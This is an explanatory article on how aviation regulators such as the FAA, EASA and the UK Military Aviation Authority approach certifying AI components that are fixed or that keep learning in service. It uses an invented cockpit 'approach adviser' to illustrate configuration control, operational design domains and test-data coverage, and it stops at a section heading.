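# Certifying AI systems whose behaviour changes with operational experience: what aviation's safety and training standards offer

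## How aviation approves aircraft and crews, and why a changing system is a problem

In aircraft certification, a public authority determines whether an aircraft design is safe enough to carry people. In the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer describes the design and shows through tests and analysis that it meets the safety rules. The authority then approves that specific design by issuing a type certificate, and each aircraft built must match that design. Pilots qualify separately on the type they will fly, and the authority continues to monitor the fleet in service.

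All of this assumes that an aircraft in service still matches what the authority approved. AI components can break that assumption. Most current ones are built with machine learning, in which engineers run a training procedure instead of writing out the rules. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the component's outputs fit a set of examples. Someone can adjust those numbers again after approval, or the component can do so itself. Its performance can also change while the numbers stay the same, because the conditions it operates in have changed.

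### From intended function to probability target

Approval begins with a statement of what each system is for. The manufacturer must show that the system performs this intended function under the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how engineers first specify the whole aircraft's functions, then allocate them to systems, assess what would happen if each function failed, and pass the resulting requirements down to individual software and hardware items.

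The failure assessment determines most of the later requirements. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance for large transport aeroplanes, defines five classes of failure condition, and the worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. The class also determines the design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the component.

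| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Corresponding level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to work reliably; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
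| Minor | Slight loss of margin or slight extra workload | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference; no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Each rate is an average: the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. It applies to one failure condition at a time. The figure of one in a billion dates from Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. It then assumed that there were no more than a hundred ways in which those systems could fail catastrophically, and shared the allowance out equally:

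10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

No manufacturer could confirm such a number by flying. A billion hours is about 114,000 years in the air for a single aircraft, whereas the US rules require 150 hours of reliability flying before approval, or 300 if the turbine engines are of a new type. Manufacturers derive the number from analysis instead. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is about one in ten billion. This calculation is invalid if a common cause can make both channels fail, so the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. It does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur.

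### Traceability, where testing runs out

Such arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break, but a mistake in a program is there from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Testers can try every case on a simple device. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex one may be impossible or impractical, so it looks at how the engineers developed the system as well as at how the system performs. Design assurance levels exist for this purpose, and they depend mainly on the consequences of failure rather than on the technology. For example, the AI method in Luettig and colleagues' case study, which recognises plugged-in devices, is level A in emergency lighting and level D in cabin lighting.

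Developers usually seek approval for software by following an industry standard, DO-178C, which the FAA recognises in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Much of the standard concerns traceability. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, every line of code must link back to its specification, so that the software does what its designers intended and nothing else. Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. A line that no test reaches suggests that a test is missing or that the code was never specified.

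Neither check works for machine learning. The FAA accepts in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that a designer cannot derive a neural network's weights from the requirements above them, or trace a given weight back to a requirement. (A neural network, the most common kind of machine-learned component, is built from many simple arithmetic units in layers.) Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

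These difficulties arise even if the network never changes after delivery, but they matter more if it does, because an engineer who does not know which weights produce a given behaviour cannot predict which behaviours a change to the weights will disturb.

### Holding the approved design still

Configuration control means knowing exactly which version of every part is approved and which version is on the aircraft. US law requires it. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a type certificate includes the type design (the drawings and specifications that define the product), the operating limitations and any other conditions the FAA has set. Once an applicant has shown that an aircraft complies, the applicant may not alter it before the FAA tests it, unless the FAA agrees. A manufacturer with a production certificate must run a quality system that ensures each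 product conforms to the approved design. A type certificate normally has no expiry date, which is sensible for a design that does not change, and it stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it.

The same regulations provide for design changes. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major, apart from special categories such as noise, and the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects still comply. If a change is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. A change also automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, which is an awkward test for AI. For modifications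 to approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, in which engineers identify what they altered, what the alteration could affect and what they must verify again.

### The crew and the fleet

A design can pass its safety assessment partly because the pilots are expected to deal with certain failures. The manufacturer then has to verify that the aircraft indicates the failure, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. The FAA does not think anyone can yet quantify pilot error usefully. It relies on the judgement of pilots and human-factors specialists, backed in complex cases by simulator or flight tests, and it gives no credit for a response that would take exceptional skill or strength.

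Training makes that reliance reasonable. Airline pilots qualify on a particular type, learn its modes, limits and malfunctions, and return at intervals for further checks. Qualifying by type saves a great deal of effort because aircraft of one type behave alike, so a crew can move from one to another. Once the fleet is in service, the manufacturer must report listed kinds of failure to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred, and the FAA can order corrections.

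The FAA's most demanding safety finding is that a failure is not expected to occur at all. The evidence for this finding must hold for an aeroplane built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures. If a component changes, the evidence behind those approvals can go out of date while the approvals remain formally in place.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA divides AI into two kinds according to whether the component can change in operation. A *learned* system is static in use. Its developers train it beforehand, assess it and then fix it. They may record data in service and train a better version, but each new version goes through safety assurance before release. A *learning* system contains the learning mechanism itself and goes on changing while it operates. Nobody can qualify each version of such a system, because there is no release at which to stop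 and do so, and the assurance would have to cover the learning process. (Some engineers call the two "off-line" and "on-line" learning. The FAA avoids those words because they suggest an internet connection.)

This distinction is the right starting point, and regulators base their current positions on it. But it is too coarse to cover the whole problem, because a system's behaviour can change in at least four ways, and only one of them clearly makes it a learning system in the FAA's sense.

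### Four ways of changing, and an invented example

A fictional cockpit tool, the *approach adviser*, helps to distinguish the four. During each landing approach, it takes in speed, height, descent rate, wind and runway condition. It then advises the pilots to continue or to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, but the pilots decide. The adviser is a neural network trained on recorded approaches, and it can learn from later ones.

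The approach adviser resembles a real system from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company chose this function for an early trial with the FAA because it ranked only at level D. The approach adviser might rank at a more serious level. It could malfunction by giving no advice, calling for a needless go-around, or advising the crew to continue when they should not. The last is the dangerous one, and its severity depends on how the pilots use the adviser. Bad advice might be a minor failure if they judge every approach for themselves and treat the adviser as a second opinion, but it belongs in a worse class if they rely on it.

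**Parameters that change in use.** Suppose the adviser adjusts its weights after every landing. Two initially identical aircraft, one spending the winter in Reykjavik and the other in Phoenix, would by spring hold different networks under the same part number. Configuration control would have failed, because the type design would no longer describe either aircraft. This conflicts with existing software guidance, in which the FAA wants the part number of loadable software to be verifiable once it is on board, and wants protection against anyone accidentally enabling the loading function in flight. A pilot who moves between the two aircraft may also get different advice on the same approach.

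A learning adviser can also adjust in the wrong direction without triggering a warning. Aviation rules already address similar faults, called latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the current guidance, tightened the requirements for these failures because the older rules allowed designs in which a latent failure and one further failure could bring down an aircraft. If designers cannot eliminate a serious latent failure, one accepted method is to keep the product of its failure rate and the time it can stay hidden below 1 in 1,000. A fault that arises once in 100,000 hours must therefore be found within 100 hours. No one has a comparable failure rate for a network that is changing itself, so no one can calculate how often to inspect it.

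**Retraining and release.** Suppose the manufacturer keeps the weights fixed in flight, gathers a year of recordings, retrains the network on the ground and issues version 2. Configuration control still works, because version 2 has its own part number. But engineers can no longer assume they can work out which behaviour a change will affect. If a programmer rewrites the crosswind routine in ordinary software, colleagues can list the routines that depend on it and test those again. Retraining to improve advice on wet runways may change every weight in the network, which may also change advice on dry runways. This makes it hard to argue that any such change is minor. The safe course is to repeat most of the testing, and the FAA observes in its roadmap that the need to assure each update limits how often a developer can issue one.

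**Memory around a fixed model.** In a third arrangement, nobody retrains the network. The adviser keeps notes, such as how early each captain likes to have the aircraft settled on its final path, or how past approaches to a given runway turned out. The software feeds these notes to the network along with the live data. The network and the part number are the same as on the day of approval, but the advice is different. This breaks the assumption that an inspector who knows the software version knows how the system will behave.

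Airlines already change some software settings and databases under approved procedures, and the FAA expects developers to build the modifiable part to at least the same software level as the rest. But a person ordinarily picks each value from a range that the manufacturer has checked. A store filled automatically from experience has no such range, and the number of possible contents grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no preferences make more than a million combinations. The FAA's two categories do not settle the case either, because the network is static, as in a learned system, while the product as a whole keeps adapting to experience. For safety purposes, the behaviour of the whole product seems the better guide, because that is what the crew has to work with.

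**New conditions or new users.** In the last kind of change, the equipment stays the same, but the airline opens a route to a mountain airport with steeper approaches than any in the test data, or hires pilots who trained under different procedures. This breaks the assumption that the conditions and people in the tests resemble those in service, but a configuration check would find nothing wrong. Engineers call the stated range of conditions for which they tested an AI component its operational design domain, and a gradual departure from the tested circumstances drift. The FAA asks developers of learned systems to consider from the start the conditions a product will encounter over its life. It would handle later departures through its existing programme for safety in service, as it does for conventional equipment.

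Conventional equipment can also drift out of its tested range, but engineers can usually predict the result from the design. With a neural network, they have to collect data. Pilots' behaviour can change too. If the adviser is right for two years, pilots may stop checking it, and a failure that the manufacturer classed in good faith as minor becomes major. The component's design assurance level would then be too low, even though the component itself had not changed.

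## What regulators accept at present

The FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the UK's Military Aviation Authority broadly agree that they will consider a learned system, which stays fixed in use, if its failure would do limited harm. None of them has established a way to approve a learning system, which keeps changing in operation, for a task that affects safety. They have stated these positions in plans, guidance and draft rules, but the legally binding requirements are the general certification rules, which apply to AI as to any other system.

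### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap is a plan of work and places no duties on manufacturers. The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because they specify a result without prescribing the technology. It does not expect the same of its detailed software guidance, which relies on tracing code back to requirements. The FAA therefore separates the design of a trained model from its implementation. The model is a mathematical function, and engineers need new methods to show that it is the right function. Coding that function and running it on a processor is conventional engineering, which existing standards can handle.

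For the new part, the FAA and NASA are exploring an approach called Overarching Properties, which replaces a fixed list of activities with an argument by the developer that the system has three properties: intent (the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs), correctness (the system behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything else it does is harmless). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. Testers can check that the approach adviser calls for a go-around when the aircraft is far too fast. It is much harder to show that no odd combination of wind, weight and runway produces dangerous advice, because nobody can list those combinations beforehand.

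Until general methods exist, the FAA agrees on criteria with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. It wants companies to start with functions whose failure would be minor, and with aircraft for which society accepts more risk, such as experimental aircraft and small drones. A system that could cause loss of control may need only design assurance level D on a small drone, but would normally need level A on an airliner.

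In the roadmap, the FAA also planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024, one asking applicants to disclose early any use of AI and the other listing points for the FAA and the applicant to discuss. Certification position papers, each setting out settled policy on a particular use of AI, were due in early 2026. The FAA gave no date for advisory circulars, the documents in which it normally describes an accepted way to comply. It thought internationally agreed methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years, that is, between 2027 and 2029.

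The FAA calls assurance methods for learning systems "a lower priority" and expected the work to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It suggests that these systems may need new regulations, and mentions active performance monitoring and recurrent certification as possibilities.

Pilots already return for regular checks, but recurrent certification would be less informative for a system that keeps learning. Suppose the approach adviser updates itself after every landing, on an aircraft that lands six times a day. An annual check would examine one of about 2,190 versions. The check would mean little unless someone also showed how much the adviser's behaviour could change between checks. Examiners know roughly how a pilot's skills fade over a year, but they have no such experience with a network that retrains itself.

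### EASA's levels and limits

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people give it. The table lists the four levels that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, with a hypothetical version of the approach adviser for each.

| Level | Role of the AI | The approach adviser at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recordings of past approaches in the background |
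| 1 | Assists a person, who decides and acts | Recommends a go-around, which the pilots may reject |
| 2 | Selects or performs actions under a person's oversight | Starts the go-around itself, and the pilots can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Decides on the go-around and flies it without the crew |

The levels describe how much authority a system has and do not show whether it learns, so a Level 1 adviser could rewrite its weights every night while a Level 3 system stays fixed for twenty years. Because authority and learning create separate problems, a regulator can relax its limits on one while keeping its limits on the other.

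EASA also limits the harm that a failure may cause. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets out which applications EASA will accept at first. AI parts trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer, may not be at design assurance level A or B. Those trained by unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, must be at level D. EASA set these limits because the methods for meeting its hardest objectives are not ready. For unsupervised learning, these include methods for estimating how well a model will perform on data it was not trained on.

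An approach adviser trained on labelled recordings could therefore qualify if bad advice would be a major failure at worst. If pilots came to rely on it so much that bad advice became hazardous, it would need level B and fall outside what EASA accepts.

Issue 2 is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA may still apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, which serves much the same purpose as an FAA issue paper. The central idea of Issue 2 is *learning assurance*, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. Much of this work concerns the training data, especially whether they are correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the component will operate.

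### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. The draft contains general specifications for systems at Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the draft, EASA says it does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments "at this stage". Developers are to train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented change process, and in-service monitoring is to catch any loss of performance.

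*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the website 120magl, describes the same limit as an exclusion from scope. According to it, clause DS.AI.010 excludes online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. An exclusion is weaker than a ban, because EASA could later add specifications without reversing a prohibition. The difference matters little to applicants today, since a manufacturer with an online learning system would have no specification to comply with.

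The draft is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA's responses were still outstanding on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft widens the guidance to cover Level 3, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, explains that the draft also opens a route for off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, under strict limits on criticality.

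The addition of reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in flight, because the term describes how a system learns, not when. A developer can train the approach adviser on a million simulated landings, freeze the weights and deliver a learned system. Level 3 does not establish whether learning in flight is permitted either, since it concerns authority.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

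The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, because Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the people who write aviation rules must take them into account. A manufacturer will therefore meet them through aviation certification. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that part of the Act.

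The AI Act does not prohibit learning after release, but it sets conditions on the feedback loops that can result. The refusal of online learning in aviation is therefore stricter than the general law and reflects EASA's own judgement of what engineers can show today.

The Act applies in phases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk obligations, to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. That date matters less for aircraft than for many other products, because Article 108 takes practical effect only as the EU completes its aviation rules, and EASA has not yet finished its first proposal or published its second.

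### An unfinished standard and a military notice

Even if the rules were finished, engineers would still need an agreed way to comply with them. For ordinary software, they have DO-178C. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are jointly writing a counterpart for AI, to be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. This process standard will set out how to develop AI for safety-related aviation products and how to support the approval of those products.

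Work on the standard has been slow. In 2024 the FAA could not give a publication date for it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) includes in its reference list a draft that was open for consultation in 2025. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) still described the standard as in development, with a target of December 2026. Publication alone would not make it an accepted means of compliance, because each authority decides whether to recognise it. It would also do little for learning systems, because the FAA's roadmap lists it as a standard for learned AI.

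The UK has given its military aviation community more direct advice. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a guidance notice that took effect on 10 October 2025, covers AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority recommends that early projects use a suitable training method, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, and then keep the model fixed within a defined operational design domain. Applicants for certified aircraft should agree their approach with the authority through a military version of the review item that EASA uses.

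The authority does not rule out adaptive systems, but it expects "significant certification challenges" for those that perform safety-related functions until engineers better understand how to assure them. For uncrewed aircraft outside full certification, it says an applicant could address the missing evidence by adding a safety net around the adaptive part, a manual override or a "kill" switch, or by restricting how the aircraft operates. The remaining risk must still be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

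The notice defines adaptive systems loosely, as those able to adjust their behaviour dynamically using real-time feedback. Read literally, this would include an ordinary autopilot, which constantly corrects the controls as the aircraft responds. One advantage of the broad definition is that it could also cover the approach adviser that keeps notes on captains and runways, which does not clearly belong to either of the FAA's categories.

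### Reasons for excluding learning systems

The most basic reason is that test results stop applying when a network keeps learning. A fixed network, correctly implemented, does the same arithmetic every time, so a laboratory result for a given input still holds in the air. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that neural networks break software certification's assumption that the same input always produces the same output, but this is mostly wrong for fixed networks. Their problem is that engineers cannot derive the result from the requirements. A network that keeps learning has that problem too, and its output for the same input can also change. The approach adviser might correctly reject a particular approach in March and accept an identical one in May, and the March test would then no longer describe the network in use.

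Learning in operation also bypasses the checks on data. Under EASA's proposal, developers must trace their data, keep training and test sets independent, control quality and label examples where necessary. People can do this before a release, but an adviser that learns on board would train on whatever data came in that day, including readings from a faulty speed sensor. The FAA warns that learning systems may take in anomalous or inaccurate information, or learn lessons that do not generalise, and end up performing worse than when they began.

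Labelling the training data is particularly difficult because, after a go-around, nobody finds out whether the landing would have been safe. An adviser that learned only from completed landings would see many risky approaches that ended well and few like those that pilots sensibly abandoned. It could grow steadily more tolerant of bad approaches while its record appeared to improve. Engineers on the ground can look for this bias before they retrain the adviser, though they may not find all of it.

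Responsibility is less clear too. Aviation law relies on a designer being responsible for the design, and the FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI by whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. If an adviser gives bad advice after an airline's flights have changed its behaviour, the manufacturer can reasonably object that it never tested that version, and the airline can reply that it made no changes itself. A contract could settle who pays, but investigators could not use it to determine who should have caught the fault.

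The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable. The black-box objection is too broad to count against learning systems in particular, because it would also exclude most large neural networks that no longer learn. Regulators are preparing to accept some of those in limited roles.

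These reasons justify excluding learning systems from most safety-related work for now. They are weaker grounds for a permanent ban, because most of them concern evidence that nobody has produced yet.

### What the exclusion may cost

Excluding an AI system out of caution can do harm if the system would have prevented accidents. EASA accepts the general point, saying in its September paper that some AI applications deliver a demonstrable safety benefit, in some cases one that conventional methods could not achieve. Proposed Issue 03 would give credit for this benefit. Certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and ignored the harm it prevents when it works. As mefby describes the draft, the required assurance level could be lowered by one grade for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic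 failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

That argument supports approving more AI, but it does not show that the AI should learn in operation. The learning itself would have to bring a benefit, most plausibly by correcting flaws faster. Suppose an airline group flies 200 aircraft with the approach adviser, each making six approaches a day, and engineers discover a flaw that produces bad advice once in 10,000 approaches. If a corrected version takes 180 days to approve, the fleet will make 216,000 approaches in the meantime and receive bad advice about 22 times. An adviser that corrected itself within a week would give bad advice about once.

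Self-correction can spread a new flaw just as quickly as a fix. If the adviser learned a flaw that appeared once in 1,000 approaches, and the whole fleet shared it, crews would receive bad advice more than once a day. Within 18 days, the flaw would have done as much harm as the slow approval. All these numbers are invented, but to make the comparison for a real system, a regulator would need to know how often self-correction makes things worse and how quickly someone would notice.

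Most of the 180 days in this example is also approval time. If the manufacturer could retrain on the ground and get a new version approved in two weeks, the fleet would receive bad advice fewer than two times. The complaint about delay is therefore mainly an argument for approving updates faster. The case for learning in flight is stronger where a correction cannot wait for the next release, for instance if an aircraft is damaged and begins to handle differently.

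Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2, or at the lower half of Level 3, before 2035. That is surprisingly late for Level 2, which the draft rules already cover. Collecting the missing evidence where mistakes do little harm would be more useful than waiting until then. The FAA's preference for experimental aircraft and small drones fits this approach, as does a provision in Proposed Issue 03 for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. Copies of a learning adviser could run for a year on ordinary flights with their advice hidden from the crew, and engineers could measure how far the copies diverged and whether they improved.

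### What an applicant can get approved

The table summarises the authorities' published positions. "Case by case" means the applicant must agree the evidence with the authority for each project. The EASA entries combine its current guidance with its proposed rules.

| System | FAA | EASA | Military Aviation Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, level D | Case by case; the preferred starting point | Open to applications, supervised or unsupervised | Case by case; fixed models recommended |
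| Learned, level C | Case by case, after experience at lower levels | Open to applications, supervised only | Case by case; design should reduce the AI's criticality |
| Learned, level A or B | General methods thought possible between 2027 and 2029 | Not accepted initially | No fixed bar; design should reduce the AI's criticality |
| Retrained version of a learned system | Only after safety assurance of that version | Only through a controlled, documented change | No separate rule in the notice |
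| Learning system in a safety-related role | No established method; a research topic | Not permitted under the proposed rules | Significant challenges expected; uncrewed aircraft outside full certification may need safety nets or operating limits |

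## Testing across operational situations

Regulators approve a learned system for a stated range of conditions, and a test result is evidence only about conditions like those of the test. The manufacturer of the approach adviser therefore has to describe where crews will use it, divide that operation into situations, choose test cases and show that the data fit. It also has to run enough trials to support the failure rate it claims. A later change to the adviser or its surroundings can invalidate the work done at any of these steps.

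### From the operation to the operational design domain

EASA sets objectives for describing the operational design domain but leaves the method to developers. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Developers begin with a concept of operations, a plain description of who will use the system, for which tasks and in what scenarios. Some scenarios must take the system outside its intended conditions to make the fallback clear.

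From this description, developers list the conditions in which the whole system must work. They sort the conditions into fixed surroundings such as runways, environmental conditions such as weather, and things that move, and mark each one as included or excluded. An included condition must be acceptable in every combination with the other included conditions, which is a demanding requirement. If the approach adviser's list includes wet runways and ten-knot tailwinds, the adviser must work when both occur at once.

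Engineers then identify the functions that the AI component performs and write the operational design domain for that component. This is more detailed than the list for the whole system. It records how often engineers expect each value to occur and, where possible, which sensor supplies it. The frequencies matter because an estimate of how a model will perform on new data is valid only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Part of the adviser's domain might look like this:

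| Condition | Included | Expected frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of approach path | 2.5° to 3.5° | Nearly all close to 3° | Navigation database |
| Tailwind | Up to 10 knots | Mostly under 5 knots | Air-data and inertial sensors |
| Runway surface | Dry or wet; snow and ice excluded | 80% dry, 20% wet | Airport report |

A new route with a five-degree approach path would fall outside the range in the first row. But if the airline moved its aircraft to a rainier region, where half the landings were on wet runways, every value would stay within range. Only a comparison with the expected frequencies would show that the old test results no longer described the operation.

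### Deriving the domain from recordings

Experts can usually give the range of each condition but find it much harder to say which combinations occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives the domain from recordings instead. The method treats each recorded state as a point in a space with one dimension per condition, and gives each point an influence that fades with distance. A new state is inside the domain if the combined influence of the recorded points exceeds a threshold. Engineers decide what share of genuine states they are willing to exclude by mistake, then set the threshold using recordings they have held back.

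The researchers tried this on two experimental collision-avoidance networks, one giving vertical instructions and the other horizontal. They had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical network and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They knew the intended domains, so they could check the method's results. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of genuine states, more than 99% of the test states that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. However, it identified only 59% of the states in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover the rest.

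A simpler approach is to draw the tightest convex boundary around all the data, but this boundary also includes any holes in the data. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, the convex boundary wrongly included 55% of test points from that region. The new method wrongly included 4%, and less than 1% after the researchers marked points in the region as forbidden.

For approval, missing part of the domain is better than including too much. The more serious weakness is that the method identifies the conditions aircraft have flown in, which may differ from those in which the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the recordings remain in the domain, and they have not tested the method on service data that differ from the development data.

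If the manufacturer redrew the adviser's domain each year from the latest recordings, steep mountain approaches would enter the domain simply because crews had flown them, and drift would move the boundary that engineers rely on to detect drift. The manufacturer can reasonably use new recordings to propose a larger domain, but the approved boundary should stay in place until someone has tested the addition.

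### Situations and test cases

Conditions such as wind speed vary continuously, so engineers divide each one into bands and treat each combination of bands as a situation. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) counts them for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that gives vertical instructions. Its inputs are the height difference between two aircraft (100 bands), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bands each), the time until they are closest (60) and the previous instruction (9), which gives 55,296,000 situations.

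The researchers first ignored the previous instruction and assumed that the other aircraft flies level, which left 192,000 situations. They then removed situations that could not plausibly lead to a collision. An aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can climb or descend about 530 feet in ten seconds. If it is 1,000 feet above another aircraft with ten seconds left, it cannot come within the 100 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 situations. An existing set of 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations to cover the domain, but the result shows that a large dataset can still miss most of the relevant situations.

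The speed limit is a sound reason to exclude a situation from testing. The fact that the aircraft are moving apart is a weaker reason, because a faulty network could command a reversal that brings them together. The earlier simplification, ignoring the previous instruction, excluded far more situations and would be hard to justify for a system with memory. For the approach adviser, it would be like ignoring the stored notes on captains and runways, which are the part that changes.

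A situation counts as covered once one data point falls inside it, whether or not the network responded correctly, so Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Engineers still have to choose test cases and judge the network's responses.

| Test case | Example for the approach adviser | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Dry runway, light headwind, steady approach | How often is the advice wrong in ordinary service? |
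| Boundary | Tailwind just below or above 10 knots | Does the advice become unreliable near the limit? |
| Rare | Wet runway, sudden wind shift and a faulty speed sensor | Can an unusual combination produce dangerous advice? |
| Outside the domain | Snow on the runway | Does the adviser withhold its advice and alert the crew? |

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a chosen failure. The search can expose a flaw, but engineers cannot estimate a failure rate simply by counting the failures it finds, because it deliberately looks for them. The trial counts later in this section assume that cases are drawn at random and that each kind of case appears as often as it does in service.

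### Whether the data fit the domain

A dataset can include every situation and still have them in the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the expected share of data in each band, P, with the observed share, Q, and adds up the results:

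D = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

A perfect match gives zero. The researchers consider a value below 0.15 generally acceptable and a value of 0.5 or more a failure. These are working thresholds, and EASA has not set any.

For example, the expected split in the adviser's domain is 80% dry runways and 20% wet ones. If the test data are 98% dry and 2% wet, coverage is complete because both bands contain data. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.98) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.02), or about 0.30, on the border between "moderate" and "poor". On a second measure the researchers use, Cramér's V, the same data score 0.45 and fail.

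The real collision-avoidance data had similar problems. The data filled 90% of the bands for height difference, yet the divergence was 1.04. Most of the simulated encounters were within 500 feet, while the expected distribution extended to 2,800 feet. The same data scored "good" on Cramér's V. Stefani and colleagues require a dataset to pass on both measures, so a developer can't choose the more favourable one after seeing the results. They dropped the widely used chi-squared test because, with so many rows, it rejected even data that matched the expected distribution almost exactly.

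The expected distributions were assumptions based on expert knowledge, so a poor score may mean that the experts were wrong about the operation. Real recordings would help to show whether they were, and an airline could supply these from its service data after release.

These methods work on short lists of numbers but are harder to apply to images and speech, as the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final report* (2024) shows. In a two-year project for EASA, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage to aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and the results remained "fuzzy" enough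 to need expert analysis.

The consortium also describes how the two aims conflict. Developers have to give rare cases extra weight in the data for a model to learn them properly, but this makes the data less representative of service. One sensible response is to train on a dataset enriched with rare cases and test on a separate set with realistic proportions.

MLEAP also studied generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on data it has not seen. In some cases it is possible to calculate a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how much worse a model will do on new data than on the data already available. MLEAP obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but its bounds for deep networks (those with many layers) were inconclusive. Even a precise bound depends on assumptions about the data, so drift can invalidate it. MLEAP designed its recommended process for models trained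 offline, and the process calls for developers to repeat the evaluations if the requirements for the whole system change.

### Collision avoidance and simulated encounters

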